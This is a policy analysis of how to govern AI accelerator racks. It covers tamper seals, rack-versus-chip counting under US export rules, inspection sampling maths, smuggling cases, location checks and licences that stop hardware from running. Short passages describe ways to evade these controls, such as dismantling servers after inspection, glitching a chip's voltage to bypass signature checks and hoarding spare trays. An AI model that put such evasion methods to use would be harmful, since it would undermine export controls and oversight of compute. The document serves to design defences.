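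Sealed trays fit current practice better. The Indian hardware vendor RDP describes replacing a whole tray as the standard repair for this type of rack. A sealed tray would already have quick-disconnect fittings for coolant and standard connectors for power and data. If one accelerator failed, a technician would pull out the tray with its seal intact and send it to a depot, the only place permitted to open it.

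Sealing all 27 compute and switch trays in every NVL72 would take more seals, though, about 15,000 across the site. Inspectors would have to sample them or use seals that a machine can read. Technicians could no longer replace a storage drive or network card inside a tray on the spot. Because the backplane would be outside the seals, the trays would have to encrypt the traffic between them.

Sealed trays also require a stock of replacements near the racks. RDP warns that waiting for a tray to clear customs can turn a four-hour repair into a two-week outage. To cover two weeks of failures, the site would need about 46 spare trays. If they held Rubin accelerators, those spares would have about as much computing power as 1,600 H100s, and a regulator would have to track them as carefully as the trays in use.

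For most purposes, sealed trays combined with locked racks and cameras look like the best compromise. The tray seals protect the accelerators, technicians can work at their normal pace, and breaking one seal exposes four accelerators instead of 72. A fully sealed rack makes more sense when the aim is to protect the whole internal network and the operator can afford the spares.

### Precedents

Small tamper-responsive devices have been on sale for decades. FIPS 140 is the US government's standard for cryptographic modules, which store and use secret keys. Its highest rating, level 4, requires a module to detect intrusion from any direction and erase its keys. Petrie and Aarne counted four devices with that rating in April 2025, from IBM and a company called Private Machines. Nobody has publicly broken any of the four, though someone broke an older IBM device. It isn't clear how well the current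 ones would resist a government.

FIPS 140 also allows for maintenance, but a module with a maintenance mode must erase its unprotected keys when someone enters that mode. A rack could follow the same rule, erasing its keys whenever it is opened and regaining them only through a new registration. But the owner of a cryptographic module buys it for its protection and can replace the whole unit when it fails. Replacing a whole rack is a much bigger decision because it costs millions.

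The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses seals to detect tampering by the equipment's owner, as an AI regulator would. Its traditional metal seal closes a wire loop around a container or door. The agency records the unique marks inside each seal before use, and inspectors later remove the seal and send it to headquarters for comparison. This suits nuclear material that may sit untouched for years. A rack that technicians open every few months would use up seals quickly, and the results of the comparison might arrive after the next repair.

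Apple said in 2024 that it takes high-resolution images of the components in each Private Cloud Compute server, then seals the server and activates a tamper switch. These servers handle some AI requests from Apple's phones and computers. Apple inspects them again when they reach the data centre, with an outside observer monitoring the process. Users' devices send data only to servers that hold a certificate from this process. A rack assembler could copy much of this procedure, but Apple designs, owns and runs its servers itself, so the seal protects them mainly against outsiders and individual employees.

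Amazon installs AWS Outposts racks at customers' sites, continues to own them, and sends its own staff to replace failed hardware. A similar contract could give NVIDIA or a server maker the sole right to open a sealed rack. Outposts customers have little reason to break into their racks, though, since they are paying Amazon to maintain them. The largest AI companies also have their own technicians and might not agree to wait for the vendor's.

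The SL5 draft is the only one of these precedents written for frontier AI systems. In it, Thiergart and colleagues call for shielded racks, built to a US National Security Agency specification for blocking radio signals, around the systems that process protected models. The shielding stops outsiders from picking up the hardware's emissions, but it doesn't seal the rack against the operator, who holds the key to the door.

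The draft's rules about people are closer to what supervised repairs would need. Only staff with the highest clearance may enter the protected area unescorted, and at least two of them must be present at all times. An escort must stay with vendors and log what they do. An inspector would presumably need an escort too. The draft also bans wireless devices from the area, so a seal that reported its condition by radio would need an exception. Thiergart and colleagues have not yet decided how much radio signal the racks must block, or whether physical isolation should apply to the rack, the room or the building.

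## What changes if licences and inspections count racks instead of chips?

Counting racks would make inspections easier but licences less precise. The first NVL72 has about as much computing power as 180 H100s, and the Vera Rubin version has about as much as 640, so a licence for "100 racks" could allow very different amounts of computing power. US export rules avoid this problem by measuring performance. A government could keep that measure for its licences and still organise its inspections by rack.

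### How US export rules count now

US rules rate a chip by its total processing performance, or TPP:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the maximum number of multiply-and-add steps the chip can theoretically perform each second, in trillions. The TPP formula doubles it because each step contains two operations. The bit length is the number of binary digits in the numbers the chip multiplies. Manufacturers usually count both operations in their advertised speeds, so the TPP is usually the advertised teraflops (trillions of operations per second) times the bit length.

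An H100 reaches 1,980 teraflops at 8 bits, and multiplying the two gives a score of 15,840. At 16 bits it is half as fast, so it gets the same score. If a chip scores differently in different formats, the highest score counts. Exporters must use the speed for dense calculations, in which the chip performs every multiplication. NVIDIA often advertises a speed twice as high, for calculations in which the chip can skip half the numbers because they are zero.

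The main control covers chips with at least 4,800 points, and chips with at least 1,600 points if they also have at least 5.92 points per square millimetre of die. The second test stops buyers from getting around the limit with many small, fast chips. These limits date from October 2023, when the Federal Register's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) replaced a more complicated set of tests.

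A system needs an export licence if it contains a chip above the limits. Arent Fox's *Summary of ECCN Changes* (2022) shows that one entry in that year's rules covers "Computers, electronic assemblies, and components" with controlled chips inside. The 2023 rule added matching paragraphs to nine entries for other kinds of product. An NVL72, one of its compute trays and a single Blackwell package therefore all need a licence for the same reason, and an exporter cannot avoid the requirement by shipping a rack in pieces.

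Exporters apply for licences to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department. They must attach a purchase order and give the total TPP of each export item, according to the regulations as reproduced in August 2026 by CustomsMobile, a website for trade rules. BIS generally limits the licence to the quantity on the purchase order. An exporter could presumably list a whole rack as one item, so BIS may not need a new law to accept applications counted in racks. The exporter would still have to give the rack's TPP, which is about 10 million for a Vera Rubin NVL72 at 8 bits.

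Officials and companies have stated the size of the largest recent licences in chips. In November 2025 the Commerce Department allowed G42, of the United Arab Emirates, and Humain, of Saudi Arabia, to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s. "GB300" can mean one Blackwell accelerator or a module with two of them and a host processor, so 35,000 could fill 486 racks or 972. Microsoft described its own licences for the Emirates that autumn as the equivalent of 60,400 A100s, a chip NVIDIA introduced in 2020, although Microsoft was shipping machines that contained GB300s.

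One US export control already applies to whole systems. It restricts exports for supercomputers in China, defined as systems with at least 100 petaflops of 64-bit performance, or 200 of 32-bit, within 41,600 cubic feet. About 35 GB200 NVL72 racks would reach the performance threshold. The rule is harder to avoid than a limit on racks because it doesn't depend on how many cabinets the owner divides the machine into.

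### Two new rules from 2026

In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) stopped presuming that it would deny licences to sell certain chips to China, and began to review applications case by case. *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) limits this change to products with less than 21,000 points of total processing performance and less than 6,500 gigabytes per second of memory bandwidth. BIS gives NVIDIA's H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples. Blackwell and Rubin accelerators are well above the first limit, so the policy doesn't cover the current NVL72 racks.

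The second rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on 19 November. It requires licences for exports to overseas data centres that provide a lot of computing power to companies based in China and other countries under US arms embargoes. It also requires licences for exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. US-headquartered companies are exempt from the five-country requirement if the exporter meets reporting conditions, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains.

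Faisal (2026), in *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs*, puts the limit for remote access at 12 million points. Data centres already above it have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence. At 8 bits, 12 million points is about 758 H100s, 300 GB200 NVL72 accelerators, or 85 Rubins. A data centre could therefore rent four GB200 racks to Chinese companies without a licence, but only one Vera Rubin rack. If the limit had been set at four racks instead, the processing power allowed without a licence would have more than tripled when Vera Rubin came out.

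### The Chip Security Act

These rules mostly apply before a sale. The Chip Security Act would require exporters to keep checking afterwards that their chips had not gone to a forbidden country. A House committee approved it 42 to 0, according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act* (2025). On 3 December 2026, Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, signalled support for adding it and other chip bills to the annual defence bill, according to a Politico report relayed in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) describes Scott as the last lawmaker whose approval the plan needed. Congress had not passed the measures as of 4 December.

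Another of the bills, the AI Overwatch Act, would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. It too is based on chip capability. The third, the MATCH Act, concerns chipmaking equipment.

*Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026), offered to the House in June, contains a version of the Chip Security Act that shows how such a law might work, though the final text could differ. Its definition of a "covered integrated circuit product" includes both chips and computers, so the Commerce Department could apply it to accelerators, trays or racks. The department could record every product's location and current user, and require anyone in the supply chain to provide that information.

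Exporters could meet the requirement in several ways:

- Someone could visit the approved site periodically and take an inventory.
- A US-headquartered company, or another that the department considers reliable, could periodically confirm that it can account for all the products. A US company would have to show that it controls their operation, repair and disposal.
- The chips could exchange signals with a trusted server to confirm their location.
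- The department could accept another method if it gave enough confidence.

The first two methods would suit racks well. A company that regularly confirms its inventory already has to know which trays are out for repair, so it could keep a rack manifest as part of the same work.

But the bill excludes host processors and network switch chips. A register that followed its definition would list a rack's 72 accelerators and probably leave out the NVSwitch chips that join them, so it wouldn't show which accelerators could work together. The bill also excludes hardware inside the United States, where many of the largest clusters are. It gives the department no mandate to require a kill switch, or location checks that need physical changes to the hardware.

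### How many H100s is one rack?

The calculation is simple once both speeds are in the same number format. At 8 bits and without skipping zeros, each accelerator in a GB200 NVL72 reaches 5 petaflops and an H100 reaches 1.98:

72 × 5 ÷ 1.98 ≈ 182 H100-equivalents

| Rack | Accelerators | Petaflops at 8 bits | H100-equivalents | TPP at 8 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GB200 NVL72 | 72 | 360 | 182 | 2.9 million |
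| Vera Rubin NVL72 | 72 | 1,260 | 636 | 10.1 million |
| Helios | 72 | about 1,400 | about 710 | about 11.2 million |

All three racks have 72 accelerators, but the Helios has almost four times the computing power of the GB200 NVL72. If each counted as one rack, a company could replace its GB200 racks with Helios racks and more than triple its computing power without using more of its allowance. A regulator could give each rack model a weight, such as 182 or 636, but the limit would then depend on a performance measure again.

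The weights would also depend on the number format. NVIDIA announced Rubin with a 4-bit speed of 50 petaflops for inference, the work of answering users' requests. H100s have no hardware for 4-bit arithmetic, so they would do the same job at 8 bits. On that comparison, a Vera Rubin rack is worth about 1,800 H100s. If BIS accepted the 50-petaflop figure, the rack would have a TPP of 14.4 million, enough to exceed the remote-access limit by itself. A treaty that set limits in H100-equivalents would have to specify the format and whose measurements count.

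H100-equivalents measure only arithmetic. Two racks with the same score can suit different work because they have different amounts of memory and different internal networks. BIS's January policy partly addresses this by separately limiting memory bandwidth. A rack register could record memory and network speeds along with the TPP, so that the government could later change how it weights each measure without reinspecting every rack.

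### How racks compare with proposed limits

The draft treaty by Aaron Scher and colleagues at MIRI would require monitoring of any connected group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s. A GB200 NVL72, which the draft lists as an example of a covered system, has about 11 times that much computing power, and a Vera Rubin NVL72 has about 40 times as much.

The rack is much too large to be the smallest unit in this treaty. Two Rubin accelerators, or seven from a GB200 NVL72, would exceed the treaty's limit on unmonitored computing power. A regulator that tracked only complete racks might not notice that a single Vera Rubin tray was missing, though the tray is equivalent to 35 H100s, twice the limit.

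US governments have set much higher limits. As Ansari recounts, a 2023 executive order required cloud companies to report clusters with fast networking and more than 10^20 operations per second. The next administration revoked it in January 2025. The AI Diffusion Rule, which the government never enforced and has now formally rescinded, would have capped many countries at 790 million TPP over three years.

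| Limit | H100s | GB200 NVL72 racks | Vera Rubin NVL72 racks |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's draft treaty | 16 | 0.09 | 0.03 |
| US remote-access rule | 758 | 4.2 | 1.2 |
| AI Diffusion Rule, cap per country | 49,900 | 274 | 78 |
| 2023 order, at 8 bits | 50,500 | 278 | 79 |

The 2023 order didn't specify a number format. At 16 bits, reaching the same limit would take about 101,000 H100s. The rack is a reasonable unit for limits this high. An error of one Vera Rubin rack is about 1% of the country cap, but it would be most of the remote-access limit.

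### How many racks would inspectors need to check?

Suppose a register lists 10,000 NVL72 racks, with 720,000 accelerators between them, and an operator has secretly removed 7,200 accelerators, or 1%. Inspectors pick racks at random from the register and go to see them. If the register has *N* racks, *D* of them have something missing, and the inspectors check *n*, their chance of finding at least one problem is approximately:

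P = 1 − (1 − D/N)^n

To find the number of checks for a chosen probability, they can rearrange the formula:

n = ln(1 − P) ÷ ln(1 − D/N)

The answer depends on how the operator removed the accelerators. If it took 100 whole racks, *D*/*N* is 1%, and the inspectors need 299 checks for a 95% chance of finding at least one. If it took one tray of four from each of 1,800 racks, *D*/*N* is 18%, and 16 checks are enough. (The formula slightly overstates the first number because it allows inspectors to visit the same rack twice. The exact figure is 294.)

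The same number of accelerators is missing in both cases. Spreading the removals over many racks makes them easier to find, because almost one rack in five has a gap. But inspectors will find a gap only if they look inside the rack. If they only count racks, they could visit all 10,000 and report that nothing was missing.

Inspectors could also ignore racks and pick accelerators at random from a chip register. They would need to check about 299 in either case, since 1% of the accelerators are missing in both. Those 299 would be spread over almost as many racks, and someone would have to find the right tray in each. Checking 16 complete racks covers 1,152 accelerators with far less walking, so it makes sense to choose racks at random and check everything in them.

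To find missing racks, it may be easier to count every rack than to sample. At about 560 racks per 100-megawatt site, 10,000 racks would fill about 18 sites. A small team could count every cabinet at a site in a day or two, and an empty position would be obvious. To hide missing racks, the operator would have to put something in the empty positions. If it installed 100 dummy cabinets, the inspectors would again need to check inside about 299 racks to have a good chance of finding one.

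These numbers hold only if an inspector always notices a problem in a rack. If inspectors miss a convincing dummy tray half the time, the effective *D*/*N* is halved, and they would need 32 checks for the missing trays and about 600 for the dummy racks. A signed answer from each accelerator would help a lot, because a dummy can't produce one.

Legitimate repairs would cause false alarms. If 3% of accelerators fail each year and each failure takes a tray out of its rack for two weeks, about 830 of the 10,000 racks will have a tray missing at any time. A sample of 16 racks would include one or two of these on average. Inspectors would have to check each missing tray against the operator's repair notices.

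Sampling also can't reliably detect small losses. To have a 95% chance of finding the only missing rack out of 10,000, inspectors would have to check 9,500. Overlooking one rack may be acceptable under a rule about large clusters, but it wouldn't be under MIRI's draft treaty, because one Vera Rubin rack is 40 times the treaty's limit. A treaty that strict would need regular signed answers from every accelerator, with inspectors following up on any that stopped answering.

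### What happens to hardware after delivery

Inspectors can verify a shipment when it arrives and still lose track of it later. In December 2025 the news site The Information reported that DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, was developing its next model with several thousand smuggled NVIDIA Blackwell chips. According to the report, intermediaries installed servers in data centres outside China, waited until the suppliers had inspected them, then dismantled them and sent the parts to China. NVIDIA said it had seen no evidence of such "phantom data centers" and called the idea far-fetched, but added that it pursued every tip.

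In March 2026 the US Justice Department charged three people with illegally diverting $2.5 billion worth of US servers and AI technology to China, according to Sputnik's *美媒：美国多家网络安全公司支持一项旨在防止人工智能芯片走私到中国和其他国家的法案* (2026). That is the price of about 800 GB200 NVL72 racks, at about $3.1 million each in 2025. An earlier set of smuggling investigations involved chips worth more than $160 million, according to the news page of MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange. Faisal reports that NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged in the Senate hearing on 3 December 2026 that people were smuggling computers with the company's chips into China.

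Whether or not the report about DeepSeek is true, the method it describes would defeat a rule that relies on one inspection at delivery. A rack register would have the additional problem that once someone takes a rack apart, the licensed rack no longer exists but its accelerators still work. With a chip register, those accelerators could be identified if they were installed in another registered rack or checked through NVIDIA's attestation service. Neither would happen in a secret data centre, so both kinds of register would show only that the hardware was missing.

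If every accelerator had to answer a challenge daily, the regulator would at least learn this within a day, perhaps while the parts were still at a warehouse or port.

### Location checks

NVIDIA's location tool estimates an accelerator's distance from a server by how long the accelerator's signed replies take to arrive. The operator can delay a reply to make the accelerator seem farther away, but can't make it seem closer without extracting the accelerator's key and using it on a machine nearer the server.

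NVIDIA first offered such checks as an option in its Fleet Intelligence software. On 30 November 2026 it announced that neoclouds (cloud companies specialising in renting out accelerators) outside the United States would have to use the software, according to Martin (2026), *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*. NVIDIA will also inspect sites in person, according to Udinmwen (2026), *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*.

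NVIDIA's location verification system already covers more than 100,000 accelerators, enough to fill about 1,400 NVL72 racks, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). NVIDIA hasn't said when the new tracking requirement will start. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, estimates that the method is accurate to about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026).

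That is good enough to distinguish Malaysia from China, but not always Malaysia from Singapore, because central Singapore is less than 20 miles from the Malaysian city of Johor Bahru. An inspector also can't use it to determine which building an accelerator is in, let alone which rack.

The industry publicly disagrees about whether governments should require this. In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, called the Chip Security Act's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor of the bill, says NVIDIA staff privately told him the company could implement them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). NVIDIA's latest announcement makes the claim of infeasibility harder to defend, at least for rough location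 checks on recent accelerators.

Checking one location per rack would save little effort, because software can signal all 72 accelerators in a rack almost as easily as one. A single response shows the location of only the accelerator that sent it, so the other 71 could be in another country. One response could establish the whole rack's location only if the accelerators had also proved that they shared an NVLink network, and no vendor is known to offer that proof.

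A tracker attached to the cabinet would be weaker than a location check that uses the accelerator's own key. Heise's *Nvidia working on tracking function for AI chips against smuggling* mentions reports that resellers in Asia remove hidden trackers from shipments before sending the hardware on. The key-based check moves with the accelerator and has no separate device to remove.

Racks are more useful for physical visits. An inspector who finds the right rack in the right place and gets signed answers from everything in it has located 72 accelerators to within about a metre. Between visits, the regulator could automatically check each accelerator for large movements, and use the visits to confirm what those checks can't detect.

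### What a rule about racks would miss

The most important gap in a rack count is the eight-accelerator server. One HGX Rubin NVL8 has the computing power of about 71 H100s, over four times the limit in MIRI's draft treaty. Nine of these servers have as many accelerators as an NVL72 rack. They don't share one NVLink network, so they are less convenient for the largest models, but they can still work together over a scale-out network.

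NVIDIA and AMD don't publish the share of accelerators they sell outside full racks. NVIDIA's statements from 2025 suggest that racks were already the larger part of its Blackwell business. In August it said it was producing about 1,000 racks a week, which is 72,000 accelerators. In October Huang said the company had shipped six million Blackwell GPUs over four quarters. He was counting dies, and each accelerator has two, so that is three million accelerators, or an average of about 58,000 a week.

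Those two statements don't give an exact share, because production was growing and the periods differ. But even if racks accounted for 80% of the three million, a rack rule would have missed 600,000 accelerators in a year, with the combined computing power of more than a million H100s.

Single cards are easier to hide than racks, and about 17 H100 cards would exceed MIRI's limit. Buyers can also use hardware that AI rules wouldn't normally cover. O'Gara and colleagues mention customers who bought large numbers of gaming GPUs and connected them to train AI, in breach of NVIDIA's terms of service. Regulators could exempt gaming cards and still watch for unusually large orders.

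A regulator who counted only racks in service could miss all the spare trays kept for them. If operators kept spares in the proportion estimated earlier, about 46 trays for every 560 racks, the owners of 10,000 Vera Rubin racks would have around 820. These would contain as many accelerators as 46 complete racks, with the computing power of about 29,000 H100s. An operator could also exaggerate its need for spares to build up an uncounted reserve.

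Other makers divide their systems differently. Google connects its accelerators in blocks of 64, and Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 has 384 accelerators in 12 compute racks, with four more racks for switches. At 16-bit precision, each of Huawei's compute racks has the computing power of about 25 H100s, a small fraction of a Vera Rubin rack's. A rule that used NVL72 racks as its unit would need a conversion for each of these designs. China's government would also have to agree to let inspectors count the Huawei racks.

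### A register of chips, of racks, or of both

The size of a chip register shouldn't be a serious obstacle. In the example above, it would have 720,000 entries instead of 10,000, which is still small for a database. O'Gara and colleagues cite an estimate that high-end data-centre AI chips made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced as of 2023, so a register could leave out almost all chips. The accelerators can already supply signed identifiers, and most of the updating could be automatic.

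A chip register also stays accurate for longer. An accelerator keeps its key when someone moves it to another tray, sells it or repairs it, while a rack's entry goes out of date with every repair. Most of the cheating methods described above, such as keeping a replaced tray or building up spares, involve moving accelerators out of racks, so a chip register is better for catching them.

A list of 720,000 accelerators with the city and owner of each doesn't show which of them share a fast network, and an inspector can't easily use it to find a particular one in a large building. A rack register shows where each accelerator is and which others share its fast network. It also gives inspectors a manageable list from which to choose random samples.

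The two work best as one database, in which each accelerator has its own entry and the entry gives its current place. That place could be a rack, an eight-accelerator server, a store of spares or a repair depot. The regulator could then check that the totals balance:

accelerators shipped = in racks + in other systems + in storage or transit + at repair depots + destroyed + missing

A rack register can supply only the first term on the right.

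Keeping the entries up to date would still require cooperation from many companies. Ansari points out that cloud providers already collect data on their hardware and its network connections for billing and maintenance, but each provider sees only its own machines, and nobody collects comparable data from companies that run their own. NVIDIA now has partial information on neoclouds because it requires lists of their customers before allocating accelerators to them, according to an article by Faisal that relays a report from The Information. A government register would need the same information from AMD, server makers and resellers, and the power to penalise anyone who didn't supply it.

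Under this arrangement, a licence would state the total TPP and the number of accelerators, and the operator would report which racks held them. If the operator replaced a GB200 rack with a Vera Rubin rack, the number of racks and accelerators would stay the same, but the operator would need permission for another 7 million TPP.

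## Could a rack require a licence to keep running, and who would control it?

A vendor could build a rack that stops working unless someone keeps renewing its licence, but no large vendor is known to sell one. The licence check would be most secure inside each accelerator, because if it were in any other part, someone could remove or replace that part and keep the accelerators running. Deciding who would sign the licences is harder, because the signer could shut down hardware that belongs to somebody else. NVIDIA has publicly opposed building that ability into its products.

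A rack that needed a new operating licence every month would soon be useless to a smuggler. Inspections can't achieve this, because an inspector can discover that a rack has disappeared but can't stop it from working.

### From proof to permission

For a rack, the procedure could go like this:

1. A lead device, such as the leader switch tray, collects a signed report and a fresh nonce from every accelerator.
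2. The licensing authority compares the reports with the rack's manifest. It could also ask about past work. Petrie and Aarne suggest making renewal depend on evidence to auditors that the owner has kept to the agreed rules.
3. The authority signs a licence that identifies the hardware and sets an expiry date or an amount of computing.
4. Each accelerator checks the signature, finds its own nonce in the licence and adds the allowance to a meter.
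5. The meter counts down as the accelerator works. If it reaches zero before a new licence arrives, the accelerator slows or stops.

If a licence had an expiry date, the accelerator would need a clock that its owner couldn't set back. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024) instead describes a licence limited by clock cycles, the ticks that pace a chip's work. Its example licence allows 10^15 cycles, which would last almost six days at two billion cycles per second.

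The accelerator doesn't have to be online for any of this, so the operator of an isolated site could carry the requests and licences on a storage device. The accelerator also has to stop by default, without needing a command. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) points out that nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to a chip that is shielded, disconnected and in an unknown place.

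### Earlier proposals for single chips

The idea began with individual chips. The think tank CNAS (2024) sketched a hardened security module that could enforce various rules on every high-performance data-centre AI chip. RAND described offline licensing the same year. O'Gara and colleagues divide RAND's scheme into a licence, a meter and a "throttling action", which reduces what the chip can do if it lacks a valid licence.

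The meter could count running time, energy, arithmetic, memory traffic or NVLink traffic. In a rack, heavy NVLink traffic suggests that many accelerators are working on one job, so a licence that metered it could limit large joint jobs without restricting small ones.

In a 2024 report, Petrie turned offline licensing into a firmware design. The accelerator records the number of the last licence it used and rejects any licence with a number that isn't higher. To stop owners resetting this record, the chip could store it in write-once fuses, but Petrie expects a chip to have only tens or hundreds of spare bits. Monthly licences over five years would need about 60 bits. The accelerator also loses any allowance left on its licence when it is switched off, so each restart would need another licence.

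In April 2024, Petrie thought that a firmware version could be in use within 12 months. No accelerator vendor is known to have shipped one.

An attacker can also bypass firmware checks by replacing the firmware, then disturbing the chip's voltage at the exact moment it checks the signature, so that a false signature passes. To make this harder, Petrie's 2025 design spreads thousands of small "security blocks" across the chip. Each block controls an essential operation, such as addition or the routing of data, and needs its own valid licence. An attacker would have to defeat most of the blocks without damaging the circuits around them.

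Ten thousand of these blocks would take up about 0.5% of an H100's area. But a manufacturer would have to design them into the chip, which would take years.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) recommends firmware that makes a chip inoperable if its licence expires or someone moves it without permission. It presents this as an imperfect safeguard that would reduce the number of smuggled chips that work.

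### What products already do

Several of the necessary parts are already sold commercially. NVIDIA's accelerators can sign reports about themselves, and the H100 checks its firmware's signature and blocks older versions. Petrie concludes from NVIDIA's public documentation that the H100 probably has the security features essential for a firmware licence.

NVIDIA also sells licences for its AI Enterprise software, priced per GPU. VMware describes managing them through either a service that NVIDIA hosts or a "delegated" service. An accelerator can run other programs without such a licence.

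The closest precedent for a hardware licence was Intel On Demand, which charged customers to activate extra features in Intel's server processors. RAND compared the programme with its own scheme. Intel is ending it, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel quietly kills controversial 'pay as you go' chip licensing initiative*. In 2021, NVIDIA restricted cryptocurrency mining on some of its products. Petrie considers licensing simpler than that kind of restriction, because the chip doesn't have to recognise what kind of work it is doing.

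The press has also called NVIDIA's security product Sentry a "kill switch", but Lacsina's *Nvidia builds hardware ‘kill switch’ to stop AI agents that go rogue* describes a system that quarantines misbehaving AI agents. No shipping accelerator or rack is known to stop working if an outside authority doesn't renew its permission.

### Where the check would sit

| Place | If someone replaces the part | Would the accelerators work without it? |
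|---|---|---|
| Accelerator | The new accelerator has its own check and needs its own licence. | No |
| Switch trays | Trays with older firmware might have no check. | Yes, but without the NVLink network |
| Management controllers | An ordinary controller would have no check. | Probably, unless the tray is designed to need an approved controller |
| Network cards | An ordinary card would restore the scale-out network. | Yes, and all 72 could still work together over NVLink |
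| Device in a spare slot | Someone could simply unplug it. | Yes |

A check in the accelerator needs the cooperation of NVIDIA or AMD, which design the chips and control their firmware. The other options are attractive because a different company could supply them. Petrie and Aarne suggest replacing the network card or management controller with a version that enforces the rules. They also note that each NVL72 compute tray has eight storage-drive slots, some of which may be empty. But they warn that added hardware may be easier for an attacker to separate from the accelerator.

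Network cards are a weaker control point in a rack than in a cluster of small servers. A job on 72 accelerators spread across eight-accelerator servers depends on the network cards, while in an NVL72 rack the same job can run entirely over NVLink. A rack without its scale-out network would keep all its computing power, although the operator would need another way to get data in and out.

A licence check in the switches would suit a limit on how many accelerators may work together. An unlicensed rack would lose its fast network, but each accelerator could still do small jobs. All nine switch trays would need the check, because the network keeps running when one is missing. Even then, the operator could connect the accelerators over the slower scale-out network.

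A management controller can restart its tray, so a modified controller could presumably shut the tray down. To discourage anyone from replacing the controller, the accelerators could require a signed message from the original one before they start. But then the accelerators would be enforcing the licence, and the controller would mainly be another part that could fail.

### One licence or 72?

Licensing racks instead of accelerators would cut the number of licences that a fleet of 1,000 racks needs at each renewal from 72,000 to 1,000. But issuing 72,000 licences would be easy to automate, since the authority could sign them all with the same private key and each accelerator would need only the matching public key.

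The number of signatures would be manageable even with Petrie's security blocks. With 1,000 blocks in each accelerator, a number Petrie uses in one calculation, the fleet would need 72 million signatures per renewal, or about 28 per second if spread over 30 days. Each accelerator would send out roughly 10 kilobytes of nonces, or 720 kilobytes per rack. That isn't much data, but the operator of an isolated site might worry that someone could hide secrets in it.

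Repairs are a stronger argument for chip licences. If a rack licence required an exact match with the manifest, it would become invalid whenever a technician removed a tray. At the 3% annual failure rate used earlier, about six accelerators would fail each day in a fleet of 1,000 racks. With chip licences, the authority would need to license only the replacements, and the other accelerators could keep running.

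It is less clear whether rack or chip licences would make mistaken shutdowns more disruptive. An error in a rack licence stops 72 accelerators at once, but chip licensing involves 72 times as many licences that could fail. If one monthly renewal in 10,000 failed by mistake, a fleet of 1,000 racks would lose one rack about every ten months with rack licences, or about seven separate accelerators every month with chip licences. The average number of accelerators lost is the same. Rack licences might even be less disruptive, because losing a single accelerator can stop a large job.

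Licensing each chip is clearly better than licensing the whole rack if an attacker breaks a check. If one device checks the licence for the whole rack, an attacker who defeats it gets 72 working accelerators. Petrie's 2025 design is meant to prevent the unauthorised use of 10,000 or more chips, and an attacker could reach that number by defeating 139 rack-level checks.

The two approaches can be combined. The authority could examine the rack as a whole and sign one file that lists the nonces of all its accelerators. Each accelerator would then check the file for itself. If a tray failed, the rest of the rack would keep running, and the authority could issue a short extra licence for the replacement.

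### Renewing the licences of 1,000 racks

Suppose an operator has 1,000 NVL72 racks and each licence lasts 30 days. If the licences all expired on the same day, an outage at the licensing authority could stop 72,000 accelerators at once, so the authority should spread the renewals out.

Suppose also that each rack applies for a new licence when the old one has 10 days left, and that the new licence replaces those 10 days. Each rack then renews every 20 days, the authority handles 50 racks a day, and every rack has between 10 and 30 days left. If the authority's servers fail, no rack stops for the first 10 days, and then 50 stop each day. A seven-day grace period, in which racks can run on an expired licence, would delay the first stoppages to day 17.

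| Length of outage | Racks stopped if they renew on the last day | Racks stopped if they renew 10 days early | Racks stopped with early renewal and seven days' grace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 days | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| 14 days | 467 | 200 | 0 |
| 21 days | 700 | 550 | 200 |
| 30 days | 1,000 | 1,000 | 650 |

A GB200 rack that costs $3.1 million and lasts five years costs its owner about $1,700 a day. If licences were renewed on their last day, a 14-day outage would waste about $5.5 million of rack time. Early renewal would reduce the loss to about $680,000, and the grace period would eliminate it.

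But an offline accelerator can't detect whether the authority has broken down or has refused to renew the licence. A smuggler would get the same seven days of grace as an honest operator, and could run a newly licensed rack for up to 37 days. Running the rack at reduced speed during the grace period would make those days less useful to a smuggler and warn an honest operator that something was wrong.

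Petrie recommends that licences last long enough, perhaps days, to restore contact with the authority by another route, such as a satellite link or a courier carrying storage devices. Shorter licences would give smugglers less time, but even an outage over a long weekend could stop racks with three-day licences.

A power failure would be more dangerous than an expired licence. In Petrie's 2025 design, an accelerator's allowance is zero whenever it powers on. If a site lost power while the authority was unavailable, none of its racks could restart, however many days their licences had left. New trays could not start either. The fleet gains about six a day, so more than 80 could be waiting for their first licence after a 14-day outage. A second licensing service that could work independently would help with both problems, but a longer grace period would not.

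### Who would hold the keys?

The accelerator vendor could probably start a licensing service soonest, since it already identifies its own devices. In 2024 Petrie argued that vendors should deliver the licences but not decide who gets them, because a vendor might approve a doubtful customer to avoid the bad publicity of a refusal.

The vendor would keep some control even if a regulator made the decision. If the check is in firmware, whoever signs the firmware can release a version without it. Petrie's security blocks avoid this because the check is part of the silicon, though outsiders would still have to inspect the design and a sample of the finished chips.

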